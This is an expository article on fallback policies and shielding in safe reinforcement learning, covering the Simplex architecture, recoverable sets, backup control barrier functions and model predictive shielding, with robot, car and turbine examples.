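# Fallback policies in safe reinforcement learning: keeping a cautious policy beside a reward-maximising one

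## Why a learning system keeps a second, cautious policy

In safe reinforcement learning, a fallback policy is a cautious policy that a system keeps alongside the one it learned by maximising reward. The learned policy normally has control, but the fallback takes over when a monitoring rule indicates that the next action could lead to harm. Control engineers built systems this way in the 1990s, mainly to install new software in running plants without damaging the plants, and researchers later applied the design to learning systems.

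### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. For example, an agent might control a warehouse robot that carries boxes from the shelves to a loading dock, where the floor ends in a one-metre drop. At each moment the robot is in some *state* (its position, its speed, what it is carrying), and the agent picks an *action*, which is a command to the motors. The robot then enters a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*, such as ten points for each box delivered minus a small penalty for every second that passes. This setup is a *Markov decision process* if the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

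A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives for every state the probability of choosing each action. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a box delivered a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% of a box delivered at once. The *value function* is the return that a policy earns on average from a given state,

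$$V_r^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

with $H$ the length of the run. Training is a search for the policy with the highest value. Since the agent starts out ignorant of what its actions do, it has to try some that do not look best at the time, which is *exploration*.

An agent that learns by exploring may discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it, as when a robot drives off a dock. Conventional algorithms also assume that the right policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails in many applications, because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. The robot that drove off the dock, for example, may be stuck on its side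 and unable to continue learning.

Training in a simulator makes the falls harmless, but it still produces the policy that best fits the reward its designers wrote down. If they rewarded boxes and speed but forgot about people walking across the platform, that policy may pass those people at full speed. Adding a penalty helps only if it is big enough. If cutting the corner of the dock gains 5 points a trip and causes a fall once in 10,000 trips, then, ignoring discounting, the short cut remains the better choice under any penalty below 50,000 points. The designers would need to know both the gain and the frequency of falls to work out that threshold.

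### One policy under a cost limit

The main alternative to a second policy is to keep a single one and train it under a limit. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function $c$, which charges for unwanted events separately from the reward, and a threshold $\xi$. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi,$$

where $V_c^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of costs. Nobody has to price a fall in boxes any more. The designers state how much cost they will accept, and a common family of algorithms adjusts the penalty during training until the policy meets the limit. These algorithms are touchy in practice. According to Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, small penalties often leave the policy unsafe, large ones leave the task undone, and the outcome depends heavily on tuning.

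A deeper difficulty is that the limit applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature. Exceeding that temperature incurs a high cost, but the process may still overheat on a particular day under a policy that satisfies the constraint, because the guarantee covers only the mean over many episodes. In Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, researchers often set the threshold at 25. A policy can meet it with a cost of 25 in every episode, or with a cost of zero in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth. Wagner and colleagues accept such limits for battery use or wear and tear, where a bad day costs money, but reject them for collisions.

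Averages do still carry some information about disasters. Call the states that the designers have declared off limits the *unsafe set*, $U$, and charge a cost of 1 for every step spent there. The chance of entering $U$ at all cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in it:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\exists t : s_t \in U\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}(s_t \in U)\right].$$

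If a run has at most 0.001 unsafe steps on average, the probability that it goes wrong is at most one in a thousand. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to design a cost. Over a run of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe state has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe one a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero then means at most $\delta$ unsafe steps on average, which caps the probability of any violation at $\delta$. Discounting loosens the cap by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, which a slightly stricter constraint corrects. A limit on expected cost can therefore limit the probability of a violation, if the cost is chosen for that purpose. Violations can still happen, and with a limit of one in a thousand, a hundred robots each making ten runs a day could average one fall a day and stay within it.

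Setting the threshold to zero would forbid falls, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero (with probability one). Standard algorithms handle a zero threshold badly. Constrained policy optimisation, a widely used method, changes the policy a little at a time, and when no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes steps that only reduce cost. Wagner and colleagues construct a two-state example in which this method gets stuck permanently. In a warehouse version of the example, all the reward is at the dock, where the robot still makes an occasional clumsy move. Going there more often would raise the expected cost, so the updates never push the robot to do so, even though a policy that goes to the dock and moves carefully would collect the reward at no cost.

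Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the available cost reduction. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost, and to the best reward possible at zero cost, when the process has finitely many states and actions and a zero-cost policy exists. This result applies to the end of training, and they assume that training happens in simulation or somewhere else where violations do no harm. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is aimed at applications in planetary exploration and healthcare, where the constraint must also hold during learning.

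### Two policies and a switching rule

The two-policy pattern leaves the reward-maximiser more or less as it is and puts something between it and the motors. The *task policy*, which papers also call the learned, advanced or performance policy, proposes an action. A *switching rule* tests the proposal against the present state. If it passes, the robot carries it out; if it fails, the *fallback policy* chooses the action instead, and that replacement is an *intervention*:

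$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if the rule accepts } (s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}), \\ a_t^{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The warehouse robot's fallback could simply be to brake to a halt. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses the same three parts for a robot that follows a path, and its rule also hands control back once the system is safe and stable. The system repeats the test at every step of every run, so the protection does not depend on an average over other runs. It also works at the start of training, before the task policy has learned anything.

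The rule has to predict what an action will lead to, and Wagner and colleagues note that methods of this type typically need an accurate model of how the system moves and can take a lot of computation. The rule also has to act early, because no fallback helps once the robot is rolling towards the edge too fast for its brakes. This is why the set of states from which the fallback can still rescue the robot matters so much.

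### Where the pattern comes from

The arrangement descends from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and which did not originally involve learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality with only minor edits to the control code. The line manager refused the change because the last attempt to modify that code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

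The usual defence against faulty software was to run copies on several computers and take a majority vote, but this makes upgrades difficult. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect because the old majority outvotes them, while upgrading the majority lets a bug bring the system down. The Simplex architecture instead lets the old and new controllers behave differently, so long as both keep the plant within stated requirements. Its developers compare this to an aeroplane's oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for cabin pressure but keeps the passengers alive. In a demonstration, they balanced a pendulum upright on a computer-controlled mount and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the control could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998)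 applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha set out the general reasoning in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides on the article, which have the same title, list its three starting postulates: complexity causes bugs, some bugs take more effort to remove than others, and every budget is finite. In a simple model of these postulates, the probability that a program completes its mission without failing is $e^{-C/E}$ in suitable units, where $C$ is the program's complexity and $E$ is the effort spent on it.

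With a budget of 10, a single program of complexity 1 is about 90% reliable. Splitting the budget among three teams whose programs vote lowers reliability to 83%, because each version is much less reliable. Reliability rises to 99.6% if half the budget goes to the complex program and half to a substitute one-tenth as complex, with a perfect test that detects when the complex program has failed. These figures are calculated from the formula rather than measured, and Sha conceded that a perfect test and independent faults are hard to achieve. The model still supports spending the money on a simple core and a good check.

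Sha's standard illustration is sorting. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, he supposes that engineers can formally verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not a fast, complicated program. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not alter, add or delete any. The wrapper then checks that the output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does. This guarantee relies only on proofs about bubble sort and the wrapper, so it would hold even if a person replaced the fast program.

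A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list, since there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. The system rejects a command that might make this impossible and accepts any other. He finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software is supposed to stay within the range that a second controller, based on the older control laws of the 747, can handle.

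The argument moves the burden of proof from the complex part to the simple one. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. If these conditions hold, the complex part can be almost anything. Foo already lists neural networks among the techniques that belong in the complex part because they are difficult to verify, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning belongs there too. In the original design, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the simple controller stayed in charge permanently once it had taken over. This suits learning badly, and later versions return control to the complex part.

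### Two promises under one name

In the sorting example, the fallback guarantees a correct answer and limits the worst-case running time to the timer plus one bubble sort. For a learning robot, these two kinds of guarantee are separate, but researchers use the word "safe" for both.

One promise is that the system never enters the unsafe set, or does so with at most some tiny probability. The other compares the learner with a *baseline policy*, an existing policy of known performance such as the program that ran the robot last year, and guarantees

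$$V_r^{\pi} \;\ge\; V_r^{\pi_{\text{baseline}}} - \varepsilon,$$

so that learning never costs more than a stated amount $\varepsilon$ of reward. Sha and colleagues drew a similar line in 1995, between safety specifications, which exclude states involving damage or injury, and performance specifications such as response time.

A guarantee of safety does not imply a guarantee of performance, or the reverse. A robot that never leaves its charging station will never fall off the dock, but it delivers no boxes. If another robot moves 24 boxes an hour where the old program moved 20, it can fall off the dock once in a thousand hours and still be well above the performance floor, unless the reward function penalises falls heavily.

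Avoiding unsafe states and maintaining a performance floor also require different fallbacks. A fallback that only has to keep the system out of the unsafe set needs no skill at the task. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that does nothing to advance the mission, but it needs a rule that predicts from the present state whether there is still time for the manoeuvre. A performance floor requires a baseline policy that does the task tolerably well. Because value is an average over runs, the evidence that the floor has held is statistical and can't come from any single moment. Methods that provide a floor limit how often the task policy acts or wait for enough data before accepting a change.

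## The fallback policy and the states it can rescue

Take a car driving straight at a wall 30 m away, with a fallback policy that does nothing except brake at 5 m/s². Under braking $a$, a car moving at speed $v$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, so from a distance $d$ it stops in time only if

$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}.$$

Here the limit is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 5 \cdot 30}$, or about 17.3 m/s (62 km/h). At 18 m/s, even if the car brakes immediately and keeps braking, it hits the wall 2.6 seconds later at 4.9 m/s. A monitor that checked only for contact with the wall would raise no alarm until the crash.

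### Unsafe, invariant and recoverable sets

For this car, the unsafe set $U$ contains only the states in which it has hit the wall. Designers can write that set down directly, but they have to work out the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the fallback policy, if it took over now and stayed in control, would keep the system out of $U$ for good:

$$R = \{\, s_0 : s_t \notin U \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ while the fallback policy acts} \,\}.$$

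For the car, $R$ consists of the combinations of speed and distance with $v^2 \le 2ad$.

A set is *invariant* under a policy if a system that starts inside it never leaves while that policy is in control. The recoverable set is invariant under the fallback, because if braking from one state avoids the wall forever, so does braking from every later state on the same path. Full braking keeps $v^2 - 2ad$ constant, so a car that starts exactly at the limit stays there until it stops with its bumper at the wall. The set of all safe states usually isn't invariant. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* explains that motors and brakes have limited strength, so from some safe states no available command is strong enough to keep the system safe.

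With weaker brakes, the recoverable set shrinks. At 4 m/s², a car 30 m from the wall can stop in time only if it is doing no more than about 15.5 m/s. A car doing 17.3 m/s has to start braking 37.5 m from the wall instead of 30 m, so the task policy loses 7.5 metres of driving solely because the brakes are weaker. A more capable fallback leaves the task policy more freedom, so it can be worth improving one that already works.

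The calculation also depends on an accurate model of the physics. If the designers assumed the car could brake at 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², a car that enters the last 30 m at 17.3 m/s hits the wall at 7.7 m/s, even though the switching rule worked as intended.

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a state *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that damage will never follow. A state is *critical* if some policy can still guarantee this but at least one available action would remove that guarantee. The states that are not supercritical make up what control theorists call the *viability kernel*, and no fallback's recoverable set can be larger than this kernel.

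Hans and colleagues used a simplified gas turbine as their test case. Burning more fuel produces more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. At each step the controller can raise or lower the fuel level by 0.05, or leave it alone. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level (with a small minimum), so it grows at fuel levels above 0.5 and fades below. The reward goes up with fuel and down with humming, and they count any step with a reward below −1 as damage.

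An agent that judged safety by its current reward could rate a state highly even though the turbine can no longer be saved. For example, when the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 2, the reward is about 3.1, far above the 1.166 per step that the best policy averages over the long run. Cutting the fuel at every step from there takes the humming to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and then 11.4, and the fourth of these steps has a reward of about −3.1. Any other sequence of actions makes the humming rise faster, and by the fourth step no fuel level earns enough to offset it.

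### Stopping, holding steady and following a rule

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it suits any machine that is safe when stationary. Designers still have to check that the machine is safe where it stops, since a car stopped on a railway crossing could be hit by a train.

Where stopping is awkward, an engineer can write a rule instead. In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to move around on a table. When it came too close to the edge, a hand-written policy forced it to turn until it no longer faced the edge. They say engineers consider such policies easy to design. The rule is easy to write, but the engineer must still calculate the distance at which the robot has to turn. As with the car, this depends on how fast the robot is moving and how quickly it can turn.

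Hans and colleagues also wrote a rule for their turbine that raises the fuel if it is at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. The fuel then alternates between 0.40 and 0.45, and at these levels any existing humming fades by 10 to 20% a step. The average reward is low, about 0.7 once the humming has faded, but the rule brings the turbine to states where it can remain. They note that many industrial plants already have a basic controller that could serve as the fallback policy, provided it acts safely.

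A *stabilising controller* makes the idea of "somewhere it can stay" precise by holding the system near an equilibrium, such as a pendulum balanced upright. To prove that it works, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state a number that falls whenever the controller is in charge, much as a marble loses height while it settles in a bowl. A system that starts below a certain value stays below it, so the states below that value form an invariant set. According to *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025), designers can often find such a set from a simplified, linear version of the equations of motion near the equilibrium. The set may be so small that the system can do very little while staying inside it, as when a pendulum must stay within a few degrees of upright.

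### Training a policy only to avoid violations

If nobody has a suitable controller, reinforcement learning can produce one, but the usual objective will not do. A policy that maximises total reward may accept one terrible step in return for many good ones. Hans and colleagues therefore changed the equation that defines the value of an action:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \, \min\!\left[\, r(s,a,s'),\; \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \right].$$

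The value is now the lowest reward the agent will ever receive if it takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible, assuming the worst of the possible next states $s'$ always follows. A policy that maximises this value makes its lowest reward as high as possible under that assumption.

They learned one such fallback from a teacher's run of only 324 steps and compared it with the hand-written rule. Exploration caused no damage with either, but with the learned fallback the system rejected actions earlier than necessary and explored less of the state space. They attribute this to the short teacher run, although the second experiment also used a coarser method of getting back to unexplored states. The smaller area had little effect on the final policies. One of their two learning methods matched the optimal average of 1.166 with either set of data, while the other reached 1.164 with the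 hand-written fallback and 1.132 with the learned one.

The turbine is deterministic. With random disturbances, there may be no policy that can rule out a violation completely, so Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace invariance with a probabilistic version. A policy is *δ-safe* if there is a set of safe states such that, from any state in the set, the next state is also in it with probability at least $1-\delta$. A system that starts in the set therefore stays there for $K$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^K$. Over a thousand steps, this guarantees only a 37% chance of staying in the set if $\delta$ is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if $\delta$ is one in a million.

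To find such a policy, Lederer and colleagues drop the task reward and train the fallback to minimise the discounted sum of a cost that is at least $\hat{c}$ in every unsafe state. The sum starts with the cost of the present state, so it can't be below $\hat{c}$ anywhere in the unsafe set. If $\bar{\xi}$ is a threshold below $\hat{c}$, then all the states whose expected total cost is at most $\bar{\xi}$ are safe. What remains is to show that the system tends to stay among them. Write $V(s')$ for the expected total cost from the next state, which is random. If

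$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta V(s')}\right] \le \xi < \bar{\xi}$$

from every state in the set, the policy is δ-safe with $\delta = e^{-\beta(\bar{\xi}-\xi)}$. The left-hand side is a kind of average that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and a larger $\beta$ means more weight. The gap $\bar{\xi}-\xi$ is a safety margin. With $\beta = 3$ and a gap of 2, for example, $\delta$ is about 0.0025.

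Ordinary training, which minimises the average cost, meets this condition if some policy can bring the cost down quickly enough from any state and the cost of unsafe states is high enough. However, this result applies to the policy that exactly minimises the average cost, and a training run only approximates that policy. The result also assumes a probability distribution over how the system might behave, which in practice comes from a model fitted to data.

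### Simulating the fallback forward

Each of these methods yields a fallback, but its recoverable set may be unknown, or known only in a small region around an equilibrium. *Backup control barrier functions* extend that region while the system runs. They start from a small set, here called the home set, that the designers have already proved invariant under the fallback. The procedure at each moment is as follows.

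1. The computer simulates the fallback from the present state over a fixed horizon, say the next few seconds.
2. If the simulated path avoids the unsafe set and ends in the home set, the present state is recoverable. The first stretch is safe because the simulation covers it, and everything afterwards is safe because the home set is invariant.
3. The computer works out how each possible action would shift this simulated path. An action passes if no point on the path moves towards the unsafe set too fast. The permitted speed depends on how much room the point has left and falls to zero when there is none.
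4. Among the actions that pass, the system carries out the one closest to the task policy's choice.

Given suitable speed limits, the fallback's own action always passes, so the fourth step always finds an allowed action. Van Wijk and colleagues stress this point because ordinary control barrier functions, which restrict how fast the real state may approach the boundary, can require more braking than the brakes can provide.

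A simplified version for the car tracks only the gap that would remain after full braking, $g = d - v^2/(2a)$, and lets it shrink at a rate of at most $g$ per second. At 10 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop. When the wall is 30 m away, the gap is 20 m and the rule permits acceleration of up to 5 m/s². When the wall is 15 m away, the gap is 5 m and the car must slow down by at least 2.5 m/s². At 10 m from the wall, the rule permits only full braking. The system therefore shifts gradually from the task policy to the fallback, whereas a plain switching rule would jump between them.

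This takes a lot of computation, because the standard method for finding how an action shifts the path solves $n + n^2$ differential equations at every step, where $n$ is the number of variables in the state. For a quadrotor with 12 variables, that is 156 equations. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reduces this to $2n$, or 24, by running part of the calculation backwards along the path. Van Wijk and colleagues instead consider only mixtures of the two policies' actions and derive an explicit formula for the smallest share of the fallback that passes the safety check. In their version of the car and the wall, this produced the same behaviour as the full search. An earlier method that set the share by a hand-tuned rule made the controls oscillate at the wall, with one policy accelerating and the other braking.

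The computer can check only finitely many points on the simulated path, so it could miss a violation between two of them. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds a margin equal to half the time between points multiplied by the fastest rate at which the distance to danger can change.

### Several fallbacks, one of them learned

The car at 18 m/s can't stop, but if the wall ended a little to its left, a swerve might still save it. With both braking and swerving available, a state is recoverable if either works, so the recoverable set is the union of the states braking can rescue and the states swerving can rescue. To check a state, the computer now simulates every fallback and counts the state as recoverable if at least one path succeeds.

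*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* uses this to train a neural network as an additional fallback without risking a violation during training. The network controls the system only outside the home sets of the hand-designed fallbacks. As a path nears one of these sets, control passes smoothly to the designed controller, which keeps the system inside. A state counts as rescued by the network only if the simulated path from it stays safe and reaches a home set. Early in training, the network may fail from almost every state, and it adds none of those states to the union. These failures happen in simulation, and the real system stays in states from which a working fallback can rescue it.

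The network's reward is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, so training pushes it to return the system to safety from further away. The simulated paths of the designed fallbacks serve as extra training data, which requires no extra computation because the safety check has already simulated them. The task policy learns at the same time and steers towards states with high task reward, so the network trains mostly near those states.

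The experiment used a pendulum with a weak motor and two designed fallbacks, one for the upright position and one for the pendulum held out horizontally. The task rewarded holding it still at 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) from upright, which was outside both fallbacks' recoverable sets. After 100 episodes, the network's set had grown to include that position. A task policy trained without protection violated the limits repeatedly. Training with the two designed fallbacks produced no violations, with or without the network, but adding the network earned more reward. The result clearly shows that better fallbacks allow better performance, but a pendulum has only two state variables and the method had its exact equations. If the simulation were wrong about where a path ends, the claim of zero violations would no longer hold.

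### Systems that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft falls if it stops, so its fallback must be a motion that can safely continue, such as a level turn inside clear airspace. The roll-and-pull manoeuvre of Auto GCAS also ends in flight. The definitions allow this, because an invariant set can consist entirely of moving states, such as all the positions and headings around a holding circle. A real aircraft can stay in such a set only while its fuel lasts.

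Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, build their method around a moving target. Their fallback, which they call the recovery mode, follows a reference path, and they certify a *tube* of states around that path. They measure distance from the path in such a way that the recovery mode always shrinks it at a known rate $\gamma$. If the fallback takes over at time $\tau$ at distance $L(\tau)$, then

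$$L(t) \le e^{-\gamma (t-\tau)}\, L(\tau).$$

This also determines how much error the system can tolerate, an allowance that the design of the car on the wet road lacked. At the edge of a tube of radius $r$, the fallback pulls the state back at a rate of at least $\gamma r$. If wind and modelling errors together push the state outwards at a rate of at most $\bar{d} \le \gamma r$, the state never leaves the tube and eventually settles within $\bar{d}/\gamma$ of the path.

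Berrueta and colleagues argue that safety engineers should certify only the fallback policy, as in the Simplex architecture, and let the task policy run unmodified until the state is about to leave the tube. Most safety methods, they say, need a trustworthy model of the system under its high-performance controller, and such models are least reliable when tyres are sliding or motors are at their limits.

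The title overstates the contrast, because the tube is itself an invariant set under the recovery mode. The paper acknowledges that its approach moves the requirement of invariance from the deployed controller to the fallback, and that backup control barrier functions already do the same. It adds the rate of return, the tolerance for error and a membership test that needs no simulation. In a two-variable example where the viability kernel could be calculated exactly, the tube covered 82.9% of the kernel's area. The tube was 31.7% larger than the region certified by a backup control barrier function with a short horizon, but that region matched the tube's area when the horizon was about twice as long.

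They also flew a simulated quadrotor past an obstacle whose exact size was unknown. The task policy planned for a ball of radius 0.30 m, smaller than any obstacle in the test, while the recovery mode allowed for the largest possible radius, 0.80 m. With an ordinary control barrier function, the quadrotor crashed in all 20 trials, unsurprisingly, since the constraint also used the 0.30 m ball. The backup version and the recovery tube both succeeded every time, but flights with the tube passed closer to the obstacle and took 22.5% less time on average (5.2 seconds against 6.7). In seven trials the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there still worked. The tube allowed a departure of only 8 cm from the recovery path, so the recovery mode probably flew much of the course. It kept control once it took over, and reached the goal because its own path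 led there. Some of the time saved must therefore come from having a fallback that was good at the task.

A moving fallback can be preferable even for a vehicle that could stop, such as a racing car at speed, because braking hard in a wet corner may cause the spin it was supposed to prevent. Berrueta and colleagues tested their method on a full-size IndyNXT car in the rain, with an aggressive racing line for the task policy and a conservative one for the fallback. The tube allowed the car to be up to 1.41 m from the conservative line if it was not drifting sideways relative to it, or to drift at up to 0.82 m/s if it was exactly on the line. They report that the system repeatedly brought the car back from the aggressive line at the limits of its grip. The onboard computer had to approximate the full calculation, and the guarantee in this test depends on the steering controller reducing both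 the distance from the line and the sideways drift on a wet track.

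## Switching by predicting the next steps with a model

A switching rule has to test the state that the proposed action would lead to, before the car acts. A car doing 15 m/s at 30 m from the wall is in a recoverable state, since brakes of 5 m/s² can stop it in 22.5 m. A rule that tested only the present state would let the task policy accelerate at 3 m/s². Half a second later the car would be 22.1 m from the wall, moving at 16.5 m/s and needing 27.2 m to stop. Even under full braking it would hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

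### The one-step check

The check needs a model $f$ that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. At every step, the check runs as follows.

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The computer predicts the state in which that action would leave the system.
3. From the predicted state, it simulates the fallback until the path reaches the fallback's invariant home set, enters the unsafe set, or exceeds a limit of $N$ steps.
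4. If the path reaches the home set first, the system carries out the proposal. Otherwise the fallback chooses the action.

For the car, the stopping-distance formula replaces the simulation. At 10 m/s and 30 m from the wall, half a second of acceleration leaves 24.6 m and a speed of 11.5 m/s. The car would then need 13.2 m to stop, so the rule allows the acceleration. At 15 m/s and the same distance, the rule forbids accelerating but just allows holding the speed, because the car would have exactly the 22.5 m it needs to stop. After that, the rule allows only full braking.

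Phan and colleagues list a test that takes less computation and ignores the proposed action. It shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one step, and gives control to the fallback whenever the current state is outside the smaller set. At 15 m/s this test would make the car brake even if the task policy proposed holding its speed, because a different action would have taken the car out of the recoverable set. For systems whose next state is uncertain, they suggest computing every state the system could reach within one step and rejecting the action if any of those states is not recoverable.

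The proof that the one-step check works is a short induction. Suppose the system is in the recoverable set $R$ at time $t$. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} f(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \in R & \text{if the proposal passes,} \\ f(s_t, a_t^{\text{fallback}}) \in R & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line holds because the rule tested exactly that condition. The second holds because the fallback never leaves its recoverable set. A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays in $R$, which contains no unsafe states.

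As in Sha's original argument, the task policy can be almost anything, even one that changes during a run. But the proof depends on an exact model, sensors that report the true state, and a recoverable starting state.

### A fallback in two parts

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed this form of the check for robots. Bastani contrasted it with proving before deployment that the robot is safe from every starting state and with every arrangement of obstacles. The computation needed for such a proof can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The one-step check follows a single path from a single state, so its computation grows only in proportion to $N$. If the computer runs out of time, it can count the proposal as failed, which reduces performance somewhat without making the robot less safe.

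Bastani's fallback consists of an *invariant policy*, which holds the robot near a safe resting point, and a *recovery policy*, which is meant to bring it there. Only the invariant policy needs a proof. The recovery policy can be a neural network of unknown quality, because the simulation tests whether it works from a given state. If it is poorly trained, the robot is slower but no less safe. If the robot is running, the recovery policy slows it to a stop and the invariant policy keeps it standing. The robot doesn't have to stop completely, because the task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposed actions passes the simulation test.

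He trained the recovery policy by reinforcement learning, starting it from states the task policy tends to visit and rewarding it for reaching the home set. His invariant policy was a linear stabilising controller, and he used an optimisation program to find a home set that the system provably never leaves under that controller.

The experiment used a simulated cart that had to travel to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Bastani trained both neural networks on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, the task policy was safe on its own and travelled further than the shielded version. With the invariant policy as the only fallback, the cart covered the least distance because it could never leave the home set.

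Bastani then extended the runs to 1,000 steps. The unshielded policy still moved the cart a long way, but almost none of the states it visited were safe, while both shielded versions stayed safe throughout. The longer runs are the better argument for the shield, because the unshielded policy's failures had not appeared in the 200-step runs. The guarantee does not quite apply here, because the proof of the home set requires polynomial equations of motion, and Bastani had to approximate the cart's equations to get them into that form.

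If the fallback can only stop, a robot can get stuck in front of an obstacle while its task policy keeps proposing to drive into it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed recovery action with a planner. When the task policy's proposed action fails the safety check, the planner searches for a safe action that also makes progress, considering both the next few steps and the expected long-run reward. The stuck robot could then drive round the obstacle. The task policy also learns from these plans, so it should need them less often.

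Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, ran both versions on four tasks in which a point has to steer round obstacles to a goal that gives a reward of 30. Bastani's method averaged rewards of 8.3, −1.8, −0.7 and −1.1, and the planner averaged 32.7, 20.2, 4.3 and 11.3. The fallback in these tasks brakes to a standstill, which probably explains most of the difference. On a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, the planner did slightly worse (81.2 against 85.1). Neither version entered an unsafe state, but Goodall and Belardinelli removed all noise from these runs because both methods assume a known and deterministic system. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), this family of methods also needs a description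 of the safe states for planning, such as a map of the obstacles.

### Adding up small risks

Wind or noisy sensors prevent the computer from predicting the next state exactly, and for many machines nobody knows the equations of motion. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the designers have a fallback and its home set, but that the system must learn a model of its own motion as it runs. They call a state *$\epsilon_t$-recoverable* if, with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$, the system stays safe and reaches the home set when the task policy acts for one step and the fallback acts for the next $N$ steps. The task policy may act only from such states.

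Every time the rule accepts a proposal, it relies on a prediction that has a chance of at most $\epsilon_t$ of being wrong. If the system ever enters the unsafe set, at least one of those predictions must have been wrong. The probability of that is no more than the sum of the separate risks:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\text{a violation by time } T\right] \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \epsilon_t.$$

This holds even if the errors are not independent. At a risk of one in 10,000 per step, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 98%, and a run of 1,000 steps with at least 90%. For a run with no fixed end, the allowances must shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. If they shrink as $1/(t+1)^2$ and add up to 0.02, the allowance at the thousandth step is about one in 80 million, so the rule becomes far stricter as the run goes on.

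To estimate the risk, Goodall and Belardinelli use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts each change in the state as a bell curve. The curve is narrow where the system has gathered a lot of data and wide where it has little. Starting from the present state, the computer predicts a bell curve for the next state, feeds it back into the model, and repeats this $N$ times. The true distribution soon stops being an exact bell curve, so at each step the computer replaces it with a bell curve that has the same mean and spread. The result is a chain of ellipsoids, each of which should contain the state at one future moment. A proposal passes if all the ellipsoids fit inside the safe states and the last one fits inside the home set. Wide ellipsoids are harder to fit, so the rule is more cautious where data is scarce.

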